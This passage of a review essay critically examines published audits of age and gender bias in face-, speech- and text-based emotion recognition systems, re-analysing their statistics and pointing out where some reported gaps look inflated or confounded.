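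Both explanations are plausible, but the maps are weak evidence for them. A map shows where a network is sensitive, not what it detects there, so a forehead that matters because of a frown looks the same on the map as one that matters because of a wrinkle. The maps also differed little between age groups, although the error rates differed a lot. They varied by network too, with MobileNetV3's more scattered than those of the other two. A better test would be to smooth the wrinkles in a neutral older face and check whether the network still labels it sad.

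### Are older faces simply harder to read?

People also find the older faces in FACES harder to read, so a model could have an age gap merely because it reads faces as people do. Wang compared model and human accuracy for each expression, ignoring the label "surprise" because the raters could not choose it. The table shows the change in accuracy from young to older faces, in percentage points.

| | Neutral | Sadness | Anger | Disgust | Fear | Happiness | All |
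|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | −11.3 | −12.8 | −11.4 | −13.1 | −1.9 | −1.1 | −8.6 |
| AffectNet models | −60.7 | −10.5 | +2.2 | −1.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −11.7 |
| RAF-DB models | −9.7 | −1.3 | −18.7 | −30.5 | −37.3 | −0.3 | −16.3 |

The AffectNet models' gap in the last column is only 3 points larger than the raters', but the other columns show that this similarity is largely a coincidence. People lose 11 to 13 points on each of four expressions, whereas the AffectNet models lose accuracy mostly on one. The models misread 56% of the older neutral faces that at least nine in ten raters got right. Wang estimates that differences in how hard people found the photographs explain 29% of the models' age effect on neutral faces, with an interval of 15% to 44%. These differences explain almost none of the RAF-DB models' losses on anger, disgust and fear.

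Wang also trained a simple classifier that uses only how far 68 points on the face have moved from their position in the same person's neutral photograph. Even without information about skin texture, its accuracy was lower for older people (78.8%) than for young people (87.1%), so older people's poses seem harder to tell apart even without wrinkles. But wrinkles could still be the main reason why models classify older people's resting faces as sad or angry. This classifier doesn't test that, because it uses the neutral photograph as its starting point and never has to classify a neutral face. Wang's conclusion that the results contradict the wrinkle explanation therefore goes too far.

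Another experiment suggests that the models extract the necessary information from older faces. Wang kept each network fixed and retrained only its last layer, which turns the extracted features into a label. Training the new layer on 36 young people in FACES left gaps of 11 to 21 points. With 36 older people instead, no model was more than about 4 points worse on older faces than on young ones. The training and test photographs came from the same studio, so this does not show that the same retraining would work elsewhere.

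### Seven models on everyday photographs

Hosseini and colleagues trained or fine-tuned seven models on 404,755 images from AffectNet, ExpW, Fer2013 and RAF-DB, and tested them on 22,858 others. Two of the models, POSTER and CEPrompt, were designed for facial expressions, and the other five are general image models.

The table gives the gaps, in points, for each model's worst expression. The published bias score also covers race and two other criteria, demographic parity and treatment equality. Accuracy is the mean over the seven expressions.

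| Model | Accuracy | Equalised odds, age | Equalised odds, gender | Equal opportunity, age | Equal opportunity, gender | Published bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POSTER | 62.4% | 6.4 | 10.6 | 5.6 | 11.6 | 15.5 |
| CEPrompt | 61.7% | 5.1 | 10.2 | 7.9 | 11.6 | 15.4 |
| ViT | 59.2% | 4.7 | 13.4 | 5.8 | 11.9 | 19.0 |
| MobileNet | 57.3% | 4.9 | 12.7 | 8.3 | 11.8 | 15.6 |
| XceptionNet | 57.1% | 5.1 | 12.2 | 8.5 | 10.9 | 15.3 |
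| ResNet | 54.7% | 6.7 | 11.6 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 14.6 |
| CLIP | 47.5% | 7.3 | 11.0 | 9.4 | 15.4 | 16.7 |

Hosseini and colleagues conclude that high accuracy does not guarantee fairness. Across all seven models, accuracy and bias score are almost uncorrelated (about −0.06). ResNet has the best bias score but the second-lowest accuracy, while ViT has the worst bias score but the third-highest accuracy.

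For age and gender, however, this conclusion depends on one criterion. Treatment equality, the ratio of missed cases to false alarms, produces much larger numbers than the other three criteria, so it dominates the average. For example, it contributes 34.8 points to ViT's gender score but only 16.0 to ResNet's. Since it ignores how many mistakes a model makes, it seems a poor basis for a ranking. Averaging only the other three criteria over age and gender gives 8.9 for CEPrompt, 9.1 for POSTER, 9.4 for ViT, 9.5 to 9.7 for the next three models and 10.6 for CLIP. By this measure, the three most accurate models are the three fairest, and the least accurate model is the least fair. This undermines the claim that accuracy doesn't improve fairness, but it doesn't prove the opposite, because the differences are small and the paper gives no intervals.

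The equalised odds figures are also puzzling. Equalised odds requires similar true-positive rates across groups, yet for MobileNet and surprise, the paper reports an age gap of 5.2 points in true-positive rates and an equalised odds gap of only 0.3. The equalised odds gap would be at least 5.2 if it were the larger of the true-positive and false-positive gaps, and at least 2.6 if it were their average. The equal opportunity columns are easier to interpret, and they show a larger gap for gender than for age in every model except ResNet, where the two are equal.

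In every model, the largest demographic parity gap between women and men is for happiness, at 14 to 16 points. Women's images are 17.8 points more likely than men's to be labeled "happy", so a model with POSTER's error rates would have a gap of about 15 points even if it treated both genders alike, close to POSTER's actual gap of 14.1. This difference in label frequency does not explain the gaps in true-positive rates. One possible explanation for those is that annotators seem to label the same smile "happy" more often on a woman.

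### Why the age gap looks smaller in everyday photographs

On the FACES dataset, models score 12 to 15 points lower for older adults than for young adults. Hosseini and colleagues report smaller age gaps, with true-positive rates differing by 6 to 10 points even for the expression with the largest gap. At least four differences between the audits could explain why their results differ.

**Age groups.** Only about 1% of the everyday images show people over 54. If the same is true of the test images, about 230 of those show people over 54, and fewer than a dozen of these faces show fear. With so few faces, chance alone would typically put the measured rate for fear off by about 15 points. But the published age gaps for fear are only 0.4 to 6.6 points, which would be surprising if this group counted fully. The paper also mentions a minimum of 1,000 samples per group, and the test set has too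 few images of people over 54 to meet it. The age figures therefore probably compare mostly people aged 16 to 32 with people aged 33 to 53. On FACES, the gap between young and middle-aged adults is also only 6 to 9 points.

**Estimated ages.** *Unmasking LAION-5B* reports that DeepFace, which estimated the ages in the everyday photographs, is off by an average of 4.65 years on one standard dataset. When few people are over 54, even rare errors can fill that group with younger people. Suppose 1% of people are over 54, and DeepFace puts 90% of them in the "over 54" group, along with a random 2% of everyone else. More than two thirds of the group would then be younger, and a true gap of 12 points between older and younger people would shrink to less than 4.

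The labels in FACES record the expression each person was asked to pose, but the labels in web datasets of everyday photographs record what observers saw. If a model makes the same mistakes as the observers, its wrong answers are scored as correct. FACES raters misread neutral expressions more often on older faces than on young ones, so the web labels probably contain some mistakes of this kind and hide part of the accuracy gap between age groups.

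**The choice of metric.** A serious error can look small when an audit reports only the false-positive rate for each emotion. QCS trained on AffectNet labels 30% of older people's neutral faces as sad. Neutral faces make up a fifth of the FACES photographs that don't show sadness, so this error adds 6 percentage points to the false-positive rate for sadness. An auditor would have to check the true-positive rate for neutral faces to see how serious the error is.

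On that measure the two kinds of audit partly agree. For five of the seven models that Hosseini and colleagues tested, the neutral class had the largest age gap in true-positive rates. The audit of everyday photographs could hardly have detected a problem for people over 60, so its small age gaps are weak evidence that these models work well for them. The gender gaps are more reliable because they were measured on thousands of images per group, though biased labels may affect them.

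### Facial muscle movements

Some systems detect muscle movements, such as a lowered brow or raised cheeks, and leave the interpretation to the user. This could in principle avoid some bias, since trained coders label the movements by fixed rules without deciding what someone feels. Pahl and colleagues tested two such systems, OpenFace and NISL2020, on videos that neither had been trained on. The table shows macro F1, with the number of people in brackets. The columns aren't comparable because the systems were tested on different videos and movements.

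| Age | OpenFace | NISL2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 5–14 | 0.39 (18) | 0.72 (13) |
| 15–24 | 0.37 (96) | 0.62 (166) |
| 25–34 | 0.38 (34) | 0.60 (219) |
| 35–44 | 0.31 (4) | 0.57 (23) |
| 45–54 | 0.30 (2) | 0.30 (9) |
| 55–64 | 0.14 (1) | 0.22 (9) |
| 65–74 | 0.06 (1) | 0.36 (5) |
| 75–84 | – | 0.22 (1) |

Pahl and colleagues call age the strongest bias in both systems. Scores drop steeply for older people, but OpenFace's results for everyone over 34 come from only eight people. NISL2020's results for people over 44 come from 24, many of whom probably belong to a single dataset of 25 patients with shoulder pain. That dataset has poor image quality, and NISL2020 scored only 0.27 on it overall, about as low as on the older age groups. The low scores may therefore be due more to the videos than to age. Similarly, almost all the children come from a dataset with excellent images, which could explain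 why scores are highest for children even though the training data include few of them.

Glasses may also affect the results. NISL2020's F1 for lowered brows was 0.31 without glasses and 0.09 with them, and for raised cheeks 0.70 and 0.57, though only 18 people in this test wore glasses. Older people wear glasses more often, so if an audit doesn't account for glasses, some of their effect may be wrongly attributed to age.

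The gender gap changed direction between the systems. OpenFace scored 0.40 for men and 0.35 for women, while NISL2020 scored 0.55 for men and 0.61 for women. The gap also changed direction within NISL2020 on a dataset labeled for both muscle movements and emotions, where the system detected men's movements better (0.61 against 0.56) but women's emotions better (0.44 against 0.40). These differences may not mean much, because that dataset included only 37 men and 81 women and F1 depends on base rates. Still, they show that the gender gap in one system is a poor guide to the gap in another, and that switching from emotions to muscle movements doesn't reliably remove it.

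### Vision-language models

Vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in words, can recognize emotions without being trained specifically for the task. There seems to be no published audit of how well they do this for different age groups and genders. The closest results are for CLIP, which learned from images and their captions, and CEPrompt, which also combines images with text. Hosseini and colleagues adapted both models to the usual seven emotion labels, so the gaps between groups may not be the same for a chatbot asked what emotion a face shows.

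Even overall accuracy is hard to establish. *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports accuracy above 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash but below 25% for GPT-4o and GPT-5, mostly because the two OpenAI models could not extract enough information from blurry images. But in *Reading Smiles* (2025), GPT-4o did best of ten vision-language models. All of these models are more than a year old, so neither result is strong evidence about current ones.

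Results also depend on how researchers extract a model's answer. Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues (2026), in *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models*, tested eleven open models on generated portraits that four experts had rated. When the models wrote out a list of emotions, their agreement with individual experts averaged 0.425, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The experts agreed with each other more, at 0.468. When the researchers instead asked about one emotion at a time and used the model's probability of "yes", agreement rose to 0.553. On the FACES photographs, the gain was small and inconsistent.

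This choice could also create or hide a gap between groups. For example, when asked whether a sad person looks sad, a model might assign "yes" a probability of about 55% if the person is younger and about 45% if the person is older. If it always writes the more likely answer, it will say "yes" for nearly all the younger people and "no" for nearly all the older ones. An auditor would then see a gap of 10 points in the probabilities but almost 100 in the text. An audit should use whichever output the product uses, and count a refusal or an unusable answer as a miss in the group where it occurs.

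Research on personality traits gives some reason to expect age and gender gaps in emotion recognition. *Ask Me Again Differently* (2025) put yes-or-no questions about personality traits to five vision-language models. For more than 60% of the negative traits, the models gave men a higher probability of "yes" than the overall average. Four of the five models never did this for women. People in their twenties got above-average probabilities for less than 26% of the negative traits. A model with such associations might also be more likely to label a man or an older person as angry, but nobody seems to have tested this.

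FACES would be a good first dataset for an audit because it records each person's age group and gender. For photographs without this information, auditors should not use a vision-language model to estimate ages. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026) found that open models estimated the ages of people over 70 to within five years only 8% to 32% of the time, so the labels would be least reliable for the group that most needs an audit.

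## Audits of speech-based systems

Most audits of speech systems compare women with men, and their results depend on the emotion and the dataset. The first audit found that a system did worse on women. Later audits found that systems did slightly better on women on average, with large gaps in both directions for individual emotions. Hardly anyone has tested whether these systems work equally well for children or older people.

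### How a speech emotion model works

Developers usually start with an encoder, a network already trained on large amounts of speech without emotion labels. Many encoders learn by predicting hidden parts of a recording, which teaches them patterns in both the words and the voice. The encoder turns each fraction of a second into a long list of numbers. A small classifier then combines these lists over the whole recording and outputs a score for each emotion. In *Emo-bias*, Lin and colleagues keep the encoder fixed, so only the classifier learns from emotion labels. The classifier can be tiny, with two layers in the *EMO-Debias* study by Lin and colleagues.

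Gender, age and emotion all change the same features of a voice. The vocal folds vibrate about 110 times a second in a typical man, 210 times in a typical woman, and faster in children. Anger, fear and excitement also raise pitch, so a pitch of 180 hertz could come from an angry man or a calm woman. Ageing can make a voice breathier or shakier, and so can sadness or fear. A model therefore has to compare a voice with what is normal for the speaker, and it will probably make more mistakes about people whose normal voice is rare in its training data.

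Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*, studied how encoders mix up such features. They synthesised 28,800 clips in which 24 voices, which differ in gender, age band and accent, speak the same 120 sentences in the same ten styles, such as angry or bored. They also proved a formula for a simplified encoder:

mean squared difference = δ² × Λ / m

The left side is the squared difference between two groups' average scores, averaged over all classifiers that use only the dimensions of the encoder's output that carry the words. On the right, δ is the distance between the two groups' average voices, m is the number of dimensions that carry the words, and Λ measures, from 0 to 1, how much these dimensions overlap with those that carry the voice.

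The measured differences had a correlation of 0.93 with the overlap. The proof also works with emotion in place of words. If emotion and voice overlap in an encoder, a typical classifier will score two groups differently even when they say the same things in the same style. But the formula describes average scores, so it doesn't show how many more errors the classifier will make for either group.

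### The first measurement

Gorrostieta, Lotfian and colleagues (2019) were the first to measure the gender gap, in *Gender de-biasing in speech emotion recognition*. Working at Cogito, a company interested in call-centre audio, they trained a network to predict activation (arousal) from clips in MSP-Podcast, a collection of English podcasts. At least five listeners had rated each clip on a seven-point scale. The concordance correlation coefficient between predictions and ratings was 0.68 overall, but 0.23 lower for women than for men.

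They suggest two explanations. Only 18% of the training clips came from women, compared with 67% of the test clips. The network also used a traditional summary of the sound spectrum instead of a pretrained encoder, and this summary suits low voices better. A voice produces sound at multiples of its pitch, and the recordings contained nothing above 4,000 hertz. A voice at 110 hertz has 36 multiples in that range and a voice at 210 hertz has only 19, so the higher voice gives a less detailed picture of the spectrum.

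The gap of 0.23 may overstate the difference in errors if women's true scores varied less than men's. Gorrostieta and colleagues also split the clips into high and low activation and compared the share of each that the model recognised. Summed over both classes, women's disadvantage was only 6.7 points. This figure could be too small, because the sum lets differences in opposite directions offset each other. A model that rated every woman as more agitated than she was would recognise more of women's high-activation clips and fewer of their low-activation ones, and the two effects would partly cancel.

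### Ninety-six models on six datasets

Lin and colleagues carried out a much larger audit in *Emo-bias*. They paired each of 15 pretrained encoders and one traditional set of sound features with each of six datasets, four in English and two in Mandarin, which gave 96 models. For each emotion, they subtracted the F1 score for men from the score for women.

Macro F1 was slightly higher for women than for men overall. The difference was on average 2.5 points in CREMA-D and 1.7 points in IEMOCAP, both datasets of acted English speech. In MSP-Podcast, the collection that Gorrostieta and colleagues had used, it was at most about a point in either direction.

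The gaps for some individual emotions are much larger than these small averages. In BIIC-Podcast, a collection of Mandarin podcasts, F1 was about 25 points higher for men on the neutral class and 29 points lower on happiness. In MSP-Podcast, which has the same eight labels, F1 was only about 3 points higher for men on the neutral class and about 2 points higher for women on happiness. The largest gaps in MSP-Podcast were for anger, where F1 was 8 to 10 points higher for women, and contempt, where it was usually higher for men.

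Some gaps of zero are not good evidence of fairness either. For disgust in the Mandarin podcasts, the gap was 0.0 for every encoder in the detailed results, probably because the models almost never recognised disgust in anyone.

F1 depends on base rates, so part of these gaps may come from how often each emotion occurs in women's and men's clips, rather than from different error rates. Suppose a model correctly labels 60% of happy clips and wrongly labels 20% of the other clips as happy, for both genders. If 40% of women's clips and 10% of men's are happy, its F1 is 0.63 for women and 0.35 for men, a gap almost as large as the one in the Mandarin podcasts.

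Base rates probably don't explain the gaps in the English podcasts. In the later release of MSP-Podcast used for *EMO-Debias*, about 15% of each gender's test clips are angry, and contempt is almost twice as common among women's clips as among men's. If the earlier release had a similar mix, base rates alone would produce no gap for anger and a lead for women on contempt. Lin and colleagues instead found a gap for anger and no lead for women on contempt.

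A newer study of CREMA-D confirms the gap between men and women for happiness. In *Explainable Speech Emotion Recognition*, Ogunnubi, Li and Schuller (2026) predicted the size of a model's error on each clip from the speaker's sex, age group, race and ethnicity, plus 100 numbers from the encoder. Sex had its largest effect for happiness, where both models they tested made larger errors on men. In *Emo-bias*, women's F1 for happiness in CREMA-D was about 9 points higher than men's.

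The two studies disagree about sadness. Ogunnubi and colleagues found larger errors for women, while *Emo-bias* found scores about 8 points higher for women. The difference may come from how the emotions were labelled. Ogunnubi and colleagues describe the emotions in their data as balanced, which is consistent with labels that record the emotion each actor was asked to perform. *Emo-bias* uses labels based on what listeners heard. If listeners hear sadness more often in women, a larger share of women's recordings will be labelled sad, which raises F1 for women.

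### Training data or encoder?

All 96 models share the same classifier design, so Lin and colleagues suspected that the gaps came from the emotion datasets or the encoders. To test the datasets, they calculated how much more often each emotion label occurs among women's clips than among men's, and correlated these differences with the F1 gaps, with each emotion as one data point.

For each dataset, the next table gives the mean of their correlations over the 16 models. The last column shows how large a single correlation must be to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level.

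| Dataset | Speech | Emotions | Mean correlation | Needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP-Improv | Acted, English | 4 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| CREMA-D | Acted, English | 6 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| IEMOCAP | Acted, English | 9 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| NNIME | Acted, Mandarin | 11 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| BIIC-Podcast | Natural, Mandarin | 8 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| MSP-Podcast | Natural, English | 8 | 0.40 | 0.71 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that the training labels influence the gaps strongly in acted speech and moderately in natural speech. The correlations are calculated over too few emotions to support that distinction. A correlation of 0.77 over six emotions has a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.97, and a correlation of 0.40 over eight has an interval from −0.42 to 0.86. Only 23 of the 96 correlations are individually significant. The 16 models for each dataset also aren't independent confirmations, because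 they are trained on the same labels and tested on the same clips.

The fact that all 96 correlations are positive is more convincing, but it doesn't prove that the models learned anything from the difference in labels. The test clips come from the same datasets as the training clips, so an emotion that is more common among women in the training clips is usually more common among women in the test clips too, and that alone raises women's F1. Repeating the analysis with true-positive and false-positive rates would show how much of the correlation remains.

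Lin and colleagues checked whether each encoder places women's voices closer than men's to pleasant-sounding clips. All 15 did, though the strength of the association varied about sixfold. They then tested whether encoders with a stronger association produced models that did relatively better on women's pleasant emotions and men's unpleasant ones. The correlation ranged from −0.58 to 0.56, depending on the dataset and the clips used to measure the association. Four of the 48 correlations were significant, two positive and two negative, which looks like chance.

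The study that introduced this measure of encoder bias found that the bias does carry over to emotion predictions. Lin and colleagues point out that its classifier was trained on only 1,800 clips, while each of theirs was trained on at least 4,000.

The size of the gap also varies more across datasets than across encoders. Averaged over the six datasets, the mean gap per emotion ranges from 4.9 to 6.3 points across the 15 encoders. Averaged over encoders, it ranges from 3.4 points in IEMOCAP to 9.7 in the Mandarin podcasts. Choosing a different encoder therefore seems unlikely to remove a gender gap. *Emo-bias* cannot show which property of the datasets matters, because they differ in language, recording conditions and listeners as well as in labels. *Is It Still Fair?* (2025) examines what happens to gender fairness when a model moves from one dataset to another.

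### The Qwen2-Audio audit

Audio-language models take a recording and a written question as input and answer in words. D'Asaro and colleagues tested four open models and audited Qwen2-Audio, which was the most accurate on most datasets. Their prompt listed the possible emotions, and a matching step turned answers such as "angrily" into the nearest label.

They report demographic parity, equal opportunity and the gap in overall accuracy, all in percentage points. The first two are averages over emotions. The class gap in the table is the mean gap in true-positive rates.

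| Dataset | Groups | Label frequency gap | Class gap | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D | Gender | 3.1 | 7.8 | 10.2 |
| CREMA-D | Age | 1.9 | 5.0 | 15.6 |
| IEMOCAP | Gender | 9.8 | 9.9 | 14.5 |
| EmoV-DB | Gender | 4.9 | 7.4 | 37.0 |
| RAVDESS | Gender | 2.3 | 12.4 | 46.6 |
| MELD | Gender | 4.9 | 9.9 | 19.3 |

D'Asaro and colleagues conclude that the model's unfairness appears mainly in overall accuracy. But at least some of the reported accuracy gaps can't be right, because they exceed the mean class gap, which is impossible if all emotions are equally common.

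RAVDESS is almost balanced across emotions. Under the naming scheme described in *EmoAra* (2026), each of the 24 actors recorded eight clips for every emotion except neutral, which has four. Each emotion therefore makes up at most 8 of an actor's 60 clips, and adds at most 13.3% of its class gap to the accuracy gap. The eight class gaps average 12.4 points and add up to 99, so the accuracy gap can be at most 13.3% of 99, or about 13 points. The reported gap of 47 points is three and a half times as large. Since the model's macro F1 on RAVDESS is 67%, a 47-point gap would mean an accuracy of roughly 90% for one gender and 45% for the other.

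The discrepancy could come from test splits that contain only one gender. Averaging over several splits doesn't explain it, because the limit applies to every split that contains both genders. D'Asaro and colleagues use the splits from *EmoBox* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a toolkit whose rules divide a dataset like RAVDESS into four parts, each with several actors. Odd-numbered RAVDESS actors are men and even-numbered ones are women, so assigning the actors to the four parts in turn would produce two parts with only men and two with only women. If the code then counted the missing gender's accuracy as zero but left that gender out of the class gaps, the accuracy gap would be far too large and the class gap would look normal.

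This is only a guess, and it can't be the whole explanation. CREMA-D is also nearly balanced, so its accuracy gaps should be no more than about 8 points for gender and 5 for age, but the reported gaps are 10 and 16. Ma and colleagues count 91 actors, so each of four parts would have more than 20. A part with no women or no men is therefore very unlikely, though a small age group could be missing from some parts.

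EmoV-DB has only four speakers according to Ma and colleagues, though D'Asaro and colleagues list seven in one place and four in another. Each part of IEMOCAP contains two people. If they are a woman and a man, the audit compares one woman with one man five times and averages the absolute differences. If accuracy varied between speakers with a standard deviation of 8 points and gender made no difference, the average gap would still be about 9 points. *Charting 15 years of progress in deep learning for speech emotion recognition* (2025) reports that speakers do differ, to a degree that depends on the dataset and task.

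A separate test of the same model suggests that the accuracy gap for MELD, a dataset of dialogue from the television series *Friends*, is also wrong. In *ERM-MinMaxGAP*, Pang, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen2-Audio on 960 English clips from a dataset derived from MELD and found an accuracy gap of 1.8 points, not 19.3. Their class gap of 7.7 points is close to the 9.9 in the table. The prompts and speakers differed, but it would be odd for those differences to change the accuracy gap by a factor of eleven and barely affect the class gap.

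The class gaps are therefore more credible than the accuracy gaps, but they are also partly due to chance. If a part of RAVDESS contains three women and three men, it has 24 clips per gender for most emotions. Even if the true-positive rate were 70% for everyone, the measured class gap would average about 11 points, so a result of 12.4 is hardly evidence of a gender gap. In CREMA-D, chance would produce only about 4 points, which makes the gender gap of 7.8 the most reliable result of the audit.

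### Other audio-language models

Pang and colleagues tested five audio-language models on *Friends* dialogue in English, German and Japanese, with the recording alone and with a transcript added. The table pools results from the three languages. The class gap is again the mean gap in true-positive rates between women and men, in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy, recording only | Class gap, recording only | Class gap, with transcript |
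|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 33.3% | 9.8 | 8.7 |
| Voxtral-Mini | 44.5% | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| GPT-4o mini audio | 44.6% | 9.6 | 8.1 |
| Kimi-Audio | 40.0% | 9.2 | 7.2 |
| Ultravox | 25.3% | 2.8 | 7.8 |

Providing a transcript narrowed the gap for four of the five models, but only by one or two points, even though written words carry no pitch. Pang and colleagues also average this gap with the gaps in false-positive rate, F1 and accuracy. The transcript narrowed that average for three models and widened it for two.

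Without a transcript, Ultravox had by far the smallest gap, but it was also the least accurate model. A model that mostly guesses is about equally inaccurate for everyone. When the transcript raised Ultravox's accuracy to 31%, its class gap almost tripled.

The gaps also varied with language, and a model with smaller gaps in one language often had larger ones in another. The German and Japanese clips keep the emotion labels of the English originals, so some errors may come from lines that another speaker delivered differently. Chance can also produce gaps. If an emotion had only 40 clips per gender and a model recognised 40% of them, the measured gap would average about 9 points even without a true gap. Pang and colleagues report all gaps without a sign, so their figures don't show whether recognition is worse for women or men.

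### Speaker age

There is much less evidence on age bias for speech than for faces. The two studies of CREMA-D cover only adult actors. D'Asaro and colleagues found a class gap of 5.0 points between age groups, smaller than the gap for gender. Ogunnubi and colleagues found modest effects of age, with larger errors for people aged 20 to 35 than for the rest on five of the six emotions. Audits of face-based systems found the opposite pattern.

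That result doesn't show that speech systems work well for older people. Ogunnubi and colleagues split the clips at random, so the same actors appear in training and testing. A model trained on an older actor's voice has an advantage it wouldn't have with a stranger's. The 100 encoder numbers in their analysis also carry information about the speaker's age and could account for part of the effect of age.

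In *How to Explore Biases in Speech Emotion AI with Users?*, Borre, Wold and colleagues (2025) had twelve Danish teenagers and twelve adults aged 55 to 82 say "It is time to get ready" in happy, sad, angry and calm voices, in English and Danish. A model trained on MSP-Podcast estimated valence and arousal, and the researchers measured how far each estimate was from a target for that emotion.

In English, the older group was further from the target for three of the four emotions, for example 0.59 compared with 0.50 for anger. In Danish, the results were evenly split. No difference was significant, and Borre and colleagues take this as a sign that the model is fairly robust to age. But with 12 people per group, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 0.22, nearly half the average distance, so it could easily have missed a serious gap. Distance from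 the target could also come from the speakers rather than the model, since most weren't actors and many found it hard to produce an emotion on demand.

Better tests are hard to build because there are few recordings of older people. Borre and colleagues cite a survey in which only 5 of 92 datasets included people over 65. Synthetic speech like that of Shamsaie and Modarressi could fill part of the gap, because it lets an auditor change the age of a voice while keeping the sentence and style the same. In a sample of their clips, human checkers largely agreed about the voices' apparent age. However, a speech generator asked for an older voice may produce something closer to a stereotype than to how older people sound when they are angry or sad.

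No published audit seems to have tested speech emotion recognition on children. The nearest evidence is an audit of Dutch transcription systems, cited by Shamsaie and Modarressi, which found more errors for both children and older adults. Children's high voices could plausibly cause errors in emotion recognition too, particularly if a model trained on adult speech has learned to treat high pitch as a sign of excitement or fear.

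## Audits of text-based systems, including language models

Word-swap tests check whether a system changes its score when a text mentions a woman instead of a man, or an old person instead of a young one. Author-group tests check whether it makes more mistakes on texts written by one group than on texts written by another. Many older sentiment tools failed word-swap tests. Swaps have little effect on newer language models when they judge someone else's feelings, but the largest author-group test found that these models misread men's emotions more often than women's, as older tools do. Nobody seems to have run a comparable test that groups texts by the author's age.

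### Sentences that differ in one word

The best-known word-swap test is the Equity Evaluation Corpus, a set of 8,640 short sentences from *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018). Seven of its eleven templates have a slot for a person and a slot for one of 20 emotion words, as in "The conversation with my mom was heartbreaking". The other four have a slot for a person but no emotion word, as in "I saw my dad in the market". Ten pairs of phrases, such as "my daughter" and "my son", fill the person slot, and the average scores for women's and men's first names form an eleventh pair. This gives 11 × (7 × 20 + 4) = 1,584 comparisons per system.

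The 219 systems came from 50 teams in a 2018 competition. Each system rated tweets from 0 to 1 for anger, fear, joy, sadness or valence. The teams also had to run their systems on the template sentences, but only learned after the competition what these were for. For each system, Kiritchenko and Mohammad used a paired t-test to check whether the average difference within pairs was zero.

| Score | Higher for women | Higher for men | No significant difference |
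|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 21 | 13 | 12 |
| Fear | 12 | 23 | 11 |
| Joy | 25 | 8 | 12 |
| Sadness | 18 | 16 | 12 |
| Valence | 22 | 9 | 5 |

About three quarters of the systems (167 of 219) consistently gave one gender higher scores. The differences were small, at most 0.03 on average, although swapping the gender in one sentence changed one system's score by 0.34. The differences didn't always follow stereotypes, since more systems rated anger higher in sentences about women.

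With so many comparisons, even a trivial shift is statistically significant. If the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 0.03, a mean shift of 0.003 is enough, even after correcting for the number of systems tested. The comparisons are also not independent. Each pair of phrases appears in 144 of them, so the test counts any oddity in how a system scores "my wife" 144 times.

When the gender changed, the four emotion scores of the 52 systems without a significant difference typically rose or fell by about 0.04, roughly twice as much as those of the other systems. Most of these 52 systems also did badly on real tweets. They showed no significant difference because the increases and decreases cancelled out, so a word-swap audit should report the average size of the score changes, ignoring the sign, as well as the mean shift.

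Part of the bias comes from the labelled tweets. Kiritchenko and Mohammad included a simple system trained only on individual words from the competition's training tweets, and it also gave slightly different scores to sentences about women and men.

Commercial sentiment tools showed similar shifts when only gender changed. *Balancing Fairness and Accuracy in Sentiment Detection using Multiple Black Box Models* (2022) tested tools from Google, Amazon and IBM on sentences that differed only in the gender of perpetrators and victims. On a scale from −1 to 1, swapping gender changed scores by 0.055 to 0.059 on average, and the difference was significant in a paired t-test for all three tools. The tools' typical error compared with human ratings was about ten times as large, at 0.56 to 0.74.

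### "Old" and "young"

*Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis* (Díaz, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) describes the main word-swap test for age. The researchers took 121 sentences containing "old", "older" or "oldest" from a community of older bloggers, replaced these words with "young", "younger" or "youngest", and ran both versions through 15 sentiment tools. They report that the tools were 66% more likely to score the "young" sentences as positive.

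This figure overstates the effect. It compares positive scores only with neutral ones, and it applies to word-list tools validated on texts other than social media posts. The published coefficients imply that these tools scored about 31% of the "old" sentences and 44% of the "young" ones as positive, a relative increase of 42%. For otherwise similar tools that learn from labelled examples, the factor of 1.66 falls to 1.66 × 0.59 = 0.98, so these tools show no shift towards positive scores. When Díaz and colleagues analysed each tool separately, only 4 of the 15 were significantly more positive about "young".

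Word lists may be more vulnerable to bias because they give each word a fixed score. If a list counts "young" as positive, the word raises the score of every sentence that contains it.

Systems that learn from examples can pick up an age bias. Díaz and colleagues trained a simple classifier on more than a million tweets, and replacing "old" with "young" raised its average probability of a positive label by 6.7 percentage points. After they removed the 13,781 training tweets that contained age words, the difference fell to 0.6 points. A drop was almost certain, because words missing from the training data don't affect this kind of classifier's output, but it does show that the bias came from those tweets.

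Age swaps are harder to interpret than gender swaps because "old" and "young" often can't replace each other without changing what a sentence means. For example, one of the bloggers' sentences, "Old age is worth waiting for", makes little sense with "young", and nobody can say which score would be right. Some of the shifts that Díaz and colleagues measured may therefore be reasonable responses to a change in meaning.

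### Language models judging another person

Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and answer written instructions, can label emotions without special training. Herbert, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested six of them, including GPT-5 mini, Mistral and LLaMA, in *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*. The researchers gave the models software-written descriptions of who was in each of 1,000 photographs, what the person was doing and where. Each description had one version about a man and one about a woman, and the models could choose any number of emotions from a list of 26.

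Herbert and colleagues compare two versions of the same texts that differ only in the words for gender, and call a model unbiased if it assigns each emotion equally often in both. This criterion is demographic parity. The usual objection to it, that one group may really be angrier, does not apply here because the texts are otherwise identical.

They checked each emotion with a chi-square test, which asks whether two frequencies differ by more than chance. One model never used one of the labels, which left 155 tests. Only four had a p-value below 0.05:

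- "doubt/confusion" for GPT-4o mini
- "pleasure" for Mistral
- "anticipation" and "sensitivity" for LLaMA

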